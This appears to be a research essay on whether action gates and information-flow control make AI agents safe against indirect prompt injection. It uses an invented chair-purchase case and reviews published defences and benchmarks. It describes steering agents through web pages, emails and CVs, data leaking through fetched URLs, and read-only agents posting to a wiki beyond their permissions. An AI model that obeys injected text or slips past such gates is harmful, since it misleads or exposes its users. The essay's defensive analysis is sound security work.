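# Can an AI agent read untrusted content safely if only its actions are checked?

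## Agents that read untrusted text, and what "harmless" could mean

A large language model is a program that takes a sequence of text and predicts what comes next. An AI agent is such a model joined to software that carries out the operations the model proposes, such as opening a web page, searching a mailbox, running a command or placing an order. Companies now sell agents that do research, answer email, write software and buy goods, and most of this work involves reading text that strangers wrote. Such text is called untrusted content because its author has no authority over the agent or its user. A stranger can write a page that causes an agent reading it to serve the stranger. The usual safeguard is to assume that this will sometimes happen and check what the agent then does. But people also act on the summaries and recommendations that agents write, which a check on the agent's actions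 may not cover.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work in much the same way. The software around the model first assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. It converts this text into tokens (integers that stand for words or pieces of words) and passes them to the model, which generates new tokens in reply. The reply is either a final answer for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as "fetch" and the address of a page. After a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model gives an answer without a tool call.

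An agent's input grows as it works. In Codex, each prompt is an exact prefix of the next, so a page the agent fetched at its second step is normally still in the model's input at its twentieth. Anthropic's developer documentation describes the same accumulation, with the system prompt, conversation history, tool inputs and tool outputs all building up in one context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. When the window is nearly full, the software replaces the older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive this step. The user's original wording can therefore be lost, while something from a stranger's page can presumably remain in the summary after the page itself is gone.

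### Why the model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

Developers try to mark who wrote each piece of a prompt by giving it a role, such as system, developer, user or tool. The role is meant to determine how much weight the text deserves. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public statement of how the company wants its models to behave, ranked these roles in a chain of command. It put tool outputs and quoted text at the bottom, under the heading "No Authority". A model that followed this rule would use a web page as information and ignore any orders in it. The ranking was a target for training, and OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that its production models did not yet fully meet it. OpenAI has since reorganised the document around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026).

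Nothing in how a model works enforces such a ranking. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the software combines sources of different trust levels into a single token sequence, all of which the same network layers process. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, an attack that smuggles commands into a database through fields meant for data. Programmers can prevent that attack completely, because database engines distinguish commands from data and a properly built query keeps them separate whatever the data contains. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such distinction to rely on. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and thinks the weakness may never have a complete fix.

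In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models identify the speaker more by a text's style than by its role label. Delimiters and written warnings still help in practice, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), but they are not a hard security boundary.

### Indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection means placing text in content that an agent will read, so that the agent serves the attacker's aim instead of the user's. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV, and a recruiter's screening model takes it as an order to pass the candidate. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives two other examples. In one, an email leads an agent to find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker.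 In the other, the user asks for help choosing an apartment, and text in one listing leads the agent to recommend it over listings that suit the user better. Someone could have blocked the action that sent the bank statements, but the apartment advice reaches the user as an ordinary answer to their question.

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) measured how often such attacks work by exposing an agent called OpenClaw to 169 of them through seven channels. The agent ran on a real virtual machine with test accounts for email, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet. Between 10.7% and 29.6% of the attacks succeeded, depending on which of five models the agent used, all of them current in the spring of 2026. Training has made models more resistant since the early days, when plain commands on a page often worked, and newer models may well do better than these five. But OpenAI wrote in *Continuously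 hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its browser agent, that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, much like scams aimed at people.

The word "injection" is too narrow, because it suggests a foreign command that a good enough filter could find and remove. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks swindlers use to manipulate people. Detecting them becomes about as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) goes further. Even if researchers managed to separate instructions from data, so that an agent never obeyed anything it read on a web page, hostile data could still corrupt the agent's work. It could, for instance, change the arguments of a tool call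 that the agent had every reason to make, such as the name of a supplier that the agent has to look up.

### Action gates and human approval

If no one can guarantee that untrusted text won't mislead a model, the natural next step is to limit what a misled model can do. An action gate is a check, by software or a person, that allows or blocks an agent's proposed tool call before it runs. Zhao and colleagues write the gate as a function that takes the current context and the proposed call and returns "allow", "review" or "block". "Allow" runs the tool, "block" denies the call, and "review" pauses the agent until a person decides.

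Developers usually set gates by the kind of tool. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, a developer can approve file reading and searching in advance, so that they run without a prompt, and keep a check on tools that change something. The reasoning is that the damage comes from consequential actions, meaning tool calls with effects that matter outside the conversation, such as a payment, a deletion or a sent message. David C recommends this kind of design, in which ordinary deterministic software limits what the system can do, over trying to keep all malicious text away from the model. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects customers to mislead the worker sometimes, so it caps the refunds.

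Gates of this kind can work well on the attacks they address. Zhao and colleagues combined an input filter with a gate on tool calls and tested the pair with one of their five models, GPT-5.3-Codex. The defence stopped every harmful action in their test set before it ran, or sent it to a person, while interrupting only 1% of 899 tool calls in harmless work. They built it for their own benchmark and say the result is not a general safety claim. In their formal model, the agent produces either a tool call or a plain-language reply at each step, and the gate checks only the tool calls, so replies go out unchecked.

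A person often has to approve an agent's most serious actions. OpenAI's agents ask for confirmation before they complete a purchase or send an email, and the company advises users to check that the action looks right and that the information in it is appropriate to share. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, calls this a standard way to limit egregious failures and gives a large irreversible payment as the typical case. It also warns that the person needs enough context to understand what they are approving, and that someone who must approve many things quickly may become a "rubber stamp". Both problems get worse when the context comes from the agent.

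### The chairs from supplier B

The rest of the discussion uses an invented case. A company needs 200 office chairs. An employee asks a purchasing agent to compare three suppliers from their web pages, by price first and warranty second, and to order from the best. The agent may read anything, but it needs a manager's approval to place an order.

| Supplier | Price per chair | Warranty | Cost of 200 chairs |
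|---|---|---|---|
| A | €180 | 5 years | €36,000 |
| B | €210 | 4 years | €42,000 |
| C | €190 | 5 years | €38,000 |

The prices and warranties on the three pages are true, and anyone who applied the company's criteria to them would choose A. B's page also contains text that skews the comparison. It doesn't matter here whether this text is an order addressed to AI agents or a sales pitch to which the model gives far too much weight. The agent fetches the three pages, writes that B offers the best value overall, and proposes an order for 200 chairs from B. The gate returns "review". The manager, who has not opened the pages, reads the recommendation, finds an ordinary supplier at a believable price within the budget, and approves the order, which is then sent.

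An auditor reviewing the log would find three permitted page fetches and one order with the manager's required approval. No confidential file left the company and no money went to an unknown account. Yet the company paid €6,000 more than it had to, for chairs with a shorter warranty. The agent's recommendation is a steered output, meaning a summary, ranking, plan or recommendation that untrusted content has shifted towards the aim of whoever wrote that content.

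A stricter gate with a spending cap of €40,000 would have stopped this order, but it would also have stopped an honest recommendation of a more expensive supplier whose chairs were worth the money. A rule can test the amount and the payee because they are in the tool call, but whether B deserved to win the comparison depends on the three pages and the company's criteria.

### Three standards of harmlessness

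Whether the company's agent read B's page "safely" depends on which standard of safety we apply. At least three are in use, and they often go by the same name.

1. Authorised action: the agent takes no action that the user or the company has not permitted, counting any approval that the rules require.
2. Faithful decision: the decision that results is no worse, by the user's own criteria, than the one a faithful reading of the same sources would have produced.
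3. No influence: the untrusted content makes no difference at all to what the agent produces.

The purchase from B meets the authorised-action standard. The gate receives only a proposed call and the right person's approval, so it cannot tell whether a misleading recommendation led to that approval. One could reasonably argue that the manager did not really consent, just as a signature obtained by fraud may not bind the person who signed. But that argument shifts the question from what the agent did to how the manager came to believe that B was best.

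The purchase fails the faithful-decision standard because the company paid €6,000 more than it would have after a faithful reading, and got a year less warranty on each chair. A faithful reader treats each page as evidence about the supplier and weighs it by the user's criteria, giving no weight to the supplier's wish to win the order. Such a reader can still be wrong. If B had falsely advertised its chairs at €170, a faithful reading of the three pages might also have led to B, and the agent would have met the standard while the company lost money. The standard therefore covers only what the agent adds to or takes from its sources. Whether the sources are honest is a separate problem, which human buyers have always had. The standard also applies to decisions rather than outputs. If the manager had looked at the price list and ordered from A after all, the recommendation would still have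 been a steered output, but it would not have led to a worse decision.

This standard is hard to check in daily use. The manager in the example sees only one run and has no faithful reading to compare it with, since a company that already had one would not need the agent. Researchers can approximate the comparison in an experiment by running the same task many times with the manipulative text on the page and many times without it, then comparing the choices. They need many runs because a model's answers vary from one run to the next.

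The purchase also fails the no-influence standard, but so would a faultless purchase. If A raises its price to €220, a useful agent should stop recommending A, so A's page will have changed the output. Security researchers have an exact version of this standard, called noninterference. It is useful for particular outputs, such as the choice of a payee, but applying it to the whole comparison would make the comparison impossible.

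Meeting a higher-numbered standard does not guarantee meeting the lower-numbered ones, as four variants of the purchase show.

| What happens | Authorised action | Faithful decision | No influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's page steers the agent, the manager approves B | met | failed | failed |
| The agent compares fairly, the manager approves A | met | met | failed |
| The agent compares fairly and orders from A without asking | failed | met | failed |
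| The agent ignores all three pages and proposes B out of habit, the manager approves | met | failed | met |

The agent in the last row ignores what it reads, so the text can't manipulate it, but it still buys the wrong chairs. For someone who wants a comparison of suppliers, the second row is the good outcome, and only the faithful-decision standard distinguishes it from the first.

Published commitments mostly concern authorised action. OpenAI's stated security expectation is that ChatGPT should not take potentially dangerous actions, or transmit potentially sensitive information, silently or without appropriate safeguards. An order that a manager has approved is neither silent nor without a safeguard. OpenAI's own apartment example, where the harm is a worse recommendation, fits the company's description of prompt injection but is not covered by this expectation. The *Lifecycle and Application-Stack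 Survey* sets a somewhat different goal, which is that a model can read untrusted content for information without the content changing its goals, permissions or tool policies. The purchasing agent could meet that goal too, because it may have been trying to find the best supplier throughout and changed only its view of which supplier that was.

The measurements have the same gap. Zhao and colleagues count an attack as a success if the hostile content affected the course of events, for example the agent's plan, tool calls or final response, and the attacker's concrete goal came about. That definition is broad enough to include the sale of 200 chairs. But the five goals they tested were stealing protected information, changing security settings, running unsafe code, leaking an inbox summary and transferring cryptocurrency. The user had authorised none of these actions, so all 169 attacks could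 fail against an agent that would still recommend supplier B.

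## What a check on actions guarantees

The gate that let through the order from supplier B checked only the kind of tool and whether the manager had approved. The best developed of the stronger gates use information-flow control, a method from computer security in which software labels data, keeps the labels attached as the data moves, and checks them before doing anything that matters. This method is useful for agents because nobody has to recognise an attack. Whether a supplier's page contains a manipulative passage or an honest price list, its label records that a stranger wrote it, and the software can refuse to let a stranger's text determine where money goes.

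Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a system of this kind described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Microsoft has since released it in Agent Framework, the company's kit for building agents (Microsoft, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026), and added an experimental version to the coding agent GitHub Copilot CLI (Microsoft, *Information-flow control*).

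### Labels and the join rule

Every piece of data in FIDES carries an integrity label, a mark saying whether an untrusted party could have influenced it. The simplest scheme has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, with the ordering T ⊑ U. The ordering means that trusted data may flow into an untrusted place, while untrusted data may not flow into a trusted one. Mathematicians call a set of labels ordered in this way a lattice, provided that any two labels have a least upper bound, which they call the join and write ⊔. Data that derives from several sources takes the join of their labels:

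T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U

One untrusted source is therefore enough to make the result untrusted. *SPA* (2026) traces this part of the method to Biba's integrity model, in which low-integrity data should not influence actions that require higher-integrity inputs.

The join rule matters most when data passes through a language model. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt shaped an answer, so FIDES gives the answer the join of the labels on everything in the prompt. This is cautious, because an untrusted page makes the answer untrusted even if it had no effect on it. Costa and colleagues mention research on a more selective method, in which the system looks for the messages that influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone, but they keep the cautious rule.

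A second label covers confidentiality. It can mark data as public or secret, or it can list the people who may read the data. The join of two such lists is their intersection. If the purchasing agent combines the suppliers' public pages with an internal budget that only the employee and the manager may read, then only those two may read what it writes from these sources.

### Two policies on tool calls

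FIDES treats an agent as a loop around a planner, the component that picks the next step with the model's help. The planner has three possible actions. It can query the model, call a tool, or finish by replying to the user, and Costa and colleagues name these Query, MakeCall and Finish. Before each MakeCall, a policy engine inspects the labels. The call has a label of its own, inherited from the context in which the model proposed it, and each argument has one too. A call to tool f with arguments a₁ to aₙ thus carries the labels ℓ and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ. A policy sets a ceiling π for each of these, and the call may run only if

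ℓ ⊑ π_f and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument i.

The same group at Microsoft later gave the two basic policies convenient names. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, define them as follows:

- Trusted action: the call may run if the agent decided on it in a trusted context. The policy's author can also require particular arguments, such as a payee, to be trusted.
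- Permitted flow: a call that sends data out may run if every recipient has the right to read that data.

Consequential actions must satisfy the first condition. Calls without consequences, such as fetching a page, always run. A tool that sends data out, such as email, needs to satisfy only one of the two conditions. This lets a user with good reason send a secret to an outsider, as long as the decision came from a trusted context, where no stranger's text could have prompted it. When a call fails its policy, the engine blocks it or asks a person.

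The engine uses only the labels, which whoever wrote the page cannot edit, so its decisions don't depend on how persuasive the page is or whether anyone has seen the technique before. A filter that looks for suspicious text can't guarantee this, because it has to classify each new piece of text correctly.

### Hiding pages in variables

The join rule alone would severely limit most agents, because the first page an agent fetches makes its whole context untrusted, and every consequential action after that fails. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted results from the planner. The software stores each such result in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the name to a tool, and the software fills in the content when the tool runs. Since the planner never reads the content, its context stays trusted. The idea comes from Simon Willison's 2023 "Dual LLM"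 pattern. FIDES refines it by hiding only results that would change the context's label.

Often a model has to read the content, though, so FIDES has a second, quarantined model without access to any tools. The planner can have it extract or summarise something from a variable, and the answer goes into a new variable, which is also untrusted. The planner can also read a variable itself, but its context is untrusted from then on. The hard case for this design is a task in which the next step depends on what the page says.

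Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The planner fetches the emails into a variable, has the quarantined model summarise them, and sends the summary without seeing it. The emails cannot cause the message to be sent or change who receives it. But Costa and colleagues point out that an email could still corrupt the summary, for example by making it empty. A stricter policy could require the message text to be trusted as well, but it would block any summary of a stranger's email.

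### The chair purchase, label by label

The employee's request for 200 chairs carries T. Suppose first that the agent reads the three suppliers' pages directly. Its context carries U from the first fetch onwards, and so does everything the model then writes, including the comparison and the proposed order. Even the quantity, which came from the employee, carries U because the model wrote it in a context that contained the pages. The order therefore fails the trusted-action policy and goes to the manager.

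Now suppose the agent uses variables. The planner stores the three pages unread and asks the quarantined model which supplier is best by price and then by warranty. B's page misleads the quarantined model, and its answer, "B", goes into an untrusted variable. The planner, whose context still carries T, then proposes an order for 200 chairs from whichever supplier the variable names. Whether the order is allowed depends on how strict the policy is.

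| Step | Agent reads the pages directly | Agent keeps the pages in variables |
|---|---|---|
| Context after the request | trusted | trusted |
| Context after three fetches | untrusted | trusted |
| Name of the winning supplier | untrusted | untrusted |
| Decision to place an order | untrusted | trusted |
| Policy that checks only the decision | fails | passes |
| Policy that also checks the supplier | fails | fails |

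Under the looser policy, the company buys from B and the manager never sees the order. The labels prevent B's page from making the agent order chairs that nobody asked for, or 2,000 of them, but the page still picked the supplier. Costa and colleagues used this policy in their experiments, even for the tool that sends money.

Under the stricter policy, the order stops and the manager has to decide. An order from A based on a fair comparison would also have stopped, because A's name would have come from the same three pages with the same label. An integrity label records who could have influenced a value but not whether the influence was fair, so labels can enforce the authorised-action standard but do little for the faithful-decision standard.

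The permitted-flow policy has a similar gap. If the agent emails its comparison, the policy keeps the internal budget from reaching B, but it lets the steered recommendation go to the manager because the manager is allowed to read everything in it.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack. They paired every task with every attack goal in the same setting, using the type of attack that had worked best on the model GPT-4o. Against an ordinary agent without any policies, 152 attacks succeeded. Against FIDES with its policies switched off, 21 succeeded, because the planner could then open untrusted variables and carry on. No attack succeeded against FIDES with its policies on, or against an ordinary agent with added labels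 and policies.

These counts exclude three kinds of cases that AgentDojo had scored as successful attacks but the researchers rejected after inspecting them. In some, the policy had blocked the harmful call, but the benchmark counted the attempt. In others, the policy permitted the action, such as creating a calendar entry without participants. The rest changed only the text of the agent's answer. One of these tries to make the agent warmly recommend a particular place to a traveller. Costa and colleagues write that they don't protect against such attacks because these neither alter the sequence of tool calls nor leak confidential data.

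The zero also depends on correct labels. AgentDojo doesn't include any, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This is a reasonable way to test the mechanism, but a company that deploys an agent has no such list of where attacks will appear and can easily label data wrongly. Zhao and colleagues tested the agent OpenClaw live with five models, and all five carried out all 15 attacks that arrived through group chats. They found that OpenClaw's software passed messages from any member of the group to the model in the same role as the user's own. A labelling scheme that relied on those roles would have marked the attackers' messages as trusted, and every policy built on the labels would have allowed the resulting actions.

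The protection reduces the share of tasks agents complete. The table shows this share for each agent when it was not under attack, averaged over the four settings.

| Agent | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| FIDES, no policies | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES with policies | 50.0% | 60.8% |

Hiding results in variables thus recovers about 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, compared with labels and policies alone. Much of the remaining loss is intended, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy forbids. Some of the loss also comes from models mixing up variable names or opening variables they didn't need. o1, the stronger reasoning model, did this less. Both models date from 2024, so current ones would probably lose even less.

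Kolluri and colleagues argue that the table shouldn't be read as a simple loss, because the unprotected agent's 84% assumes that it may do anything unsupervised. In practice, developers make such an agent ask a person before each consequential action, so a fairer comparison would count how often somebody has to step in. On AgentDojo, basic label tracking cut these interventions by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the share of completed tasks. Their own agent, which takes the labels and policies into account when planning, cut them further, by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES.

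The newest system in this line, *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), extends labels to the command shell, through which coding agents run programs. The researchers compared it with a permissive sandbox, a restricted environment that asks for approval whenever it can't guarantee safety. FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task in office-type work and 22.5 times fewer on a benchmark of command-line tasks, but it completed 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points fewer tasks, respectively. In a separate test without any approvals, none of 19 attack cases succeeded, even though the researchers let the attacker dictate everything the model wrote after the injection. This is strong evidence that a gate can protect files and data even when an attacker controls the model.

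### Noninterference

The ideal behind these systems is noninterference, the property that changing the untrusted inputs changes nothing in a protected output. Costa and colleagues cite a 1982 paper by Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer for it. Let t stand for the trusted inputs, u for the untrusted ones, and O(t, u) for the output in need of protection. Noninterference holds if

O(t, u) = O(t, u′) for all t, u and u′.

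For a model that answers at random, the same equality can be required with the random choices held fixed. Noninterference is defined for a particular output, and whether it is a sensible requirement depends on which output is protected. If the employee had written "order 200 chairs from A", the payee should be the same whatever the web pages contain, so noninterference for the payee would be the right requirement. If the employee asks for the best of three suppliers, noninterference for the payee would make the company always buy from the same one, even when prices change.

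Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES guarantees a weaker property for confidentiality, called explicit secrecy. It rules out direct flows, in which secret data reaches a public place, but allows indirect flows, in which an observer learns something from the order of the agent's tool calls. They judged full noninterference too restrictive because it would in effect forbid any publicly visible write after any read of secret data.

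Integrity also has indirect flows, as one of their published runs shows. A user asks the agent to add a colleague, Alice, to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. The planner sees only placeholders for the channels' names and messages, but it can count them, and it adds Alice to the channel with no messages. Its context stays trusted throughout, yet anyone able to post in that channel could have changed the outcome by posting. Here the influence is harmless, because the user asked for a choice based on the number of messages. A system that enforced noninterference on the choice of channel would have had to refuse the task.

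*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that controls what long-running agents may do. This runtime also falls short of the ideal, and Zhang explicitly does not claim a general noninterference theorem for it.

### The reply that no policy covers

The planning loop in FIDES has three actions. Before MakeCall, the loop checks the call against the policy and aborts if it fails the check. For Finish, it returns the reply and its label without checking the policy. Costa and colleagues consider it enough to check policies just before tool calls because they treat replies to the user as inconsequential. They add that where this is inappropriate, a developer can move the check to cover every action the planner takes, including Finish.

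A developer who did so would have to either require the label T for replies, which would block every reply that draws on the web, or accept U, which would block none. The comparison of three suppliers' pages would be labelled U whether or not it was fair. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that restricting answers to text from trusted sources could make the agent much less useful. They suggest that the interface could instead show the user which text is untrusted, which is sensible but leaves the user to judge that text.

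Other designs check about the same things. The gate of Zhao and colleagues, for example, also lets replies through unchecked. They acknowledge that a gate on tool calls acts only after the model has read and reasoned, so hostile text may already have influenced the plan and the reply. They therefore add a filter that searches incoming text for known attack patterns before the model reads it, which brings back the guesswork that the gate was supposed to make unnecessary.

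Agent libOS goes somewhat further, since it treats a message to a person as a delivery that the runtime can check. Before data goes out, the runtime requires either that the recipient be cleared for it or that a human approve a one-time release. It can also require a minimum level of integrity, which a release of secret data doesn't waive. But Zhang does not claim that the system prevents untrusted text from changing a model's plan, or a trusted recipient from forwarding data after delivery. If the runtime can't control whether a recipient forwards a message, it also can't control whether the recipient acts on it, as the manager might after reading that B offers the best value.

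### The argument that gating is enough

Many developers accept these limits and still regard a good gate as sufficient. Their case rests on three premises:

1. Harm reaches the world only through effects.
2. Every harmful effect passes the gate before it happens.
3. The gate's verdict does not depend on the untrusted content.

If all three are true, a stranger's text cannot cause any action that the gate would not have allowed anyway, whatever it does to the agent's reasoning. This holds even if the agent becomes convinced that B is giving its chairs away.

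In *PlanGuard*, Gong and Deng (2026) give a good reason for concentrating on tool calls. They acknowledge that prompt injection can also produce misinformation, but they set this aside because unauthorised actions, such as deleting files or transferring funds, are much more likely to cause irreversible damage. A reader can correct a bad summary later, but a cryptocurrency transfer usually can't be reversed.

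Gong and Deng's defence uses a second planner, which is given only the user's instruction and the list of tools, to plan which calls the task should need. The software blocks any call to a tool that is not in the plan. If the tool is in the plan but the arguments differ, a language model judges whether the difference is innocent. Gong and Deng tested the defence on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attack cases, after instructing the agent to obey any command it found in a tool's output. The share of successful attacks fell from 72.8% to zero, and the defence blocked 1.49% of harmless actions.

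OpenAI made a related argument in March 2026. It assumes that some manipulation will succeed and tries to limit the impact, using what security engineers call source-sink analysis. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. The web has too many sources for anyone to close, but the developer controls the sinks, which are few. Most of the attacks that OpenAI sees against ChatGPT are attempts to extract information from the conversation and send it elsewhere. The model usually refuses. For when it doesn't, OpenAI built Safe Url, which detects when the agent is about to send out information from the conversation. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way.

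This approach puts the effort where a developer can get guarantees, and the FLOWSH result shows how far those guarantees can go. Training a model to resist manipulation has produced nothing comparable. The risk of irreversible damage seems like a good reason to secure the tool calls first. It doesn't show that the agent's other outputs are harmless, and Gong and Deng don't say that they are. A person who acts on those outputs can also cause irreversible damage. If a manipulated summary leads a manager to sign a contract that the company can't cancel, the damage is as permanent as if the agent had signed it.

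### Premise 1: harm without a tool call

Without its ordering tool, the purchasing agent can only read pages and write a comparison. In this version, it fetches the three pages, is misled by B's page, and replies that B offers the best value. The manager then orders 200 chairs from B by phone, and the company pays €6,000 too much. In the terms of FIDES, the run consists of three harmless calls and a Finish. Every label is correct and every policy is satisfied.

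Whether this refutes the first premise depends on what "effect" means. If it means a tool call by the agent, the premise is false, because the loss happened without one. If it means anything that follows from the agent's output, including what people do after reading it, the premise is true but almost trivial. With this broader meaning, the second premise fails for FIDES and for the gate of Zhao and colleagues, because neither checks replies, so no single meaning of "effect" makes both premises true for these systems.

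A defender can answer that the manager made the decision, just as people have always read biased brochures and decided for themselves. That is a fair point about responsibility, but it changes the argument by counting the manager's judgement as the final check. The second premise then holds again, and the argument depends on whether the manager's judgement is independent of what B wrote.

### Premise 2: effects that go around the gate

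Even among the agent's own operations, developers have had trouble saying which ones are effects. An agent can send data out just by reading a web page, because the request includes an address that can contain data, and the server can store it. FIDES lets such calls run freely if their policy is trivial. Because of this risk, Kim and colleagues treat every network request as an effect, including requests that only read. They cite a case in which OpenAI agents that only had permission to read web pages managed to post on a public wiki and exchange messages with other agents.

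The reply to the user can leak data in a similar way. If it contains a link or image that the user's software loads automatically, the software sends a request to the server hosting it. Microsoft recommends that the confidentiality policy treat such links as public channels when they point to unapproved hosts.

Shell commands are also difficult to check because a short command can start other programs, and nobody can reliably tell from its wording which files it will change. FLOWSH runs the command on a temporary layer over the real files, checks the resulting changes, and applies them only if the policy or the user allows. It checks each network request before sending it, because data can't be recalled once a server has received it.

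These are engineering problems, and the record suggests that engineers can solve them one at a time. A developer who routes every file change and network request through a monitor can make the second premise nearly true for what the agent's software does, but the monitor won't cover the manager's phone call. A check can also give the wrong result. In the excluded AgentDojo cases, the calendar entry was checked against the policy and allowed.

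### Premise 3: who gives the verdict

For a gate that checks only labels, the third premise holds as long as the labels are right. No matter how B rewrites its page, the page will still be labeled U. With the supplier among the arguments it checks, the trusted-action policy will always give the same verdict on an order to B.

The verdict is less independent when a language model helps reach it. When the arguments of a call differ from the plan, PlanGuard gives a judging model the user's instruction, the clean list of calls, the proposed action and the agent's reasoning for that action. An order from B would always go to this judge, because the clean list can't include the winner of a comparison that hasn't taken place yet. Untrusted content never reaches Gong and Deng's planner, but it can reach the judge through the reasoning of an agent that has read B's page.

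The dependence can be even greater when a human has to approve the action. In the chair purchase, the strict policy in FIDES works as intended. It detects that the supplier's name came from untrusted pages and stops the order until the manager approves or rejects it. But unless somebody opens the three pages, the manager can base that decision only on the recommendation, which B's page has already influenced.

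## Why a useful reader cannot be left uninfluenced

The manager could trust the agent's recommendation if B's page could not affect it. Noninterference would guarantee that, but an agent that satisfied it could not compare suppliers.

### A summary that ignores its document

Let S(d) be the answer an agent gives when the document is d. Noninterference for the answer means that S(d) = S(d′) for every pair of documents d and d′. The agent would then write the same text about a contract, a recipe and a blank page, so the text could not be a summary, and a reader would learn nothing about the document from it.

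The same reasoning limits how often an uninfluenced agent can be right. Suppose C charges €190 and A charges either €180, which makes A the best choice, or €220, which makes C the best choice. An agent that satisfies noninterference may answer at random, but it has to recommend A with the same probability p at both prices. It is then right with probability p when A is best and at most 1 − p when C is best. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so on average over the two cases the agent does no better than tossing a coin between A and C.

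Costa and colleagues use a related distinction to work out which tasks an agent can do without looking at data. They define a task t as a user's request, a list of tools, and a set D of states that the stored data might be in. For each state d, let ⟦t⟧(d) be the set of all sequences of tool calls, each ending in a reply to the user, that solve the task. The task is data independent if at least one sequence works in every state:

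⋂ ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

A task is data dependent if the right tool calls depend on the content the agent reads. Forwarding the three newest emails to a colleague on Slack is data independent, because the agent can fetch the emails and send them whatever they contain. Checking those emails for a meeting request, and creating a calendar event if there is one, is data dependent, because the planner has to learn something about their content to know whether to create the event.

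A request for a written comparison of three suppliers is also data dependent, because the reply is part of the sequence and no single reply fits every possible set of pages. But untrusted content can influence a data-independent task too. Costa and colleagues classify their example of the emailed summary as data independent because the planner makes the same calls every time, yet an email can corrupt the summary. Ordering from whichever supplier a variable names is data independent for the same reason, and B's page can determine which supplier that is.

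Costa and colleagues sorted the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark by hand, which gives an idea of how much ordinary work requires reading.

| Setting | Fixed calls, no model has to read the content | Fixed calls, but a model has to read the content | Calls depend on the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
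| Slack | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

Only the tasks counted in the first column of numbers can run without a model reading what the tools return. They are a minority in every setting, and the travel setting has none.

One compromise is to limit how much the content can influence the agent. For the meeting request, FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, so the emails contribute only one bit to the planner's choice. Costa and colleagues consider a yes-or-no answer unlikely to carry an injection, and they allow for policies that let consequential actions depend on it. This works against an attacker who wants the agent to do something unrelated to the task, but it does little against B. A choice among three suppliers contains only about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3), and B only needs to influence that choice to win an order worth €42,000.

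The no-influence standard therefore rules out any task whose answer depends on what the agent reads. Anyone who wants such a task done has to accept some influence from strangers and decide which influence is legitimate.

### Obeying the user and treating everything else as data

The usual proposal is that an agent should take orders only from its user and developer and treat all other text as data. Anthropic adopts a version of this in *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how it wants its models to behave. It asks Claude to treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information, not commands it must follow. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not simply follow them, but should consider their presence when deciding how to help the user.

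OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec also gave such text no authority unless a user or developer delegated authority to it. A user might, for example, ask the model to follow the security procedures on a company wiki. If an attacker has altered the page, the user has unknowingly delegated authority to the attacker. OpenAI therefore wanted the model to ask for confirmation before a potentially harmful action whenever it was unclear where an instruction came from.

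Without some exception of this kind, agents would be much less useful. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the examples of learning to use a programming interface from its documentation and following links on a web page. Both involve following directions that somebody else wrote. A more nuanced rule would have to find the instructions in the data and then decide which ones the agent should follow. Conventional software can base this second step on control-flow integrity policies, which specify whether a program may execute new instructions, but agents have no equivalent.

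Text can also change what an agent does without containing any instruction. In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case, in which the text was also unrelated to the task. They gave agents an argument against their initial view on a controversial topic, such as climate geoengineering, and had them restate the new view in their own words. The agents then did web research or programming. In web research, they took 56% longer and visited 16.3% more domains than in a baseline condition. In programming, they finished faster and made larger revisions.

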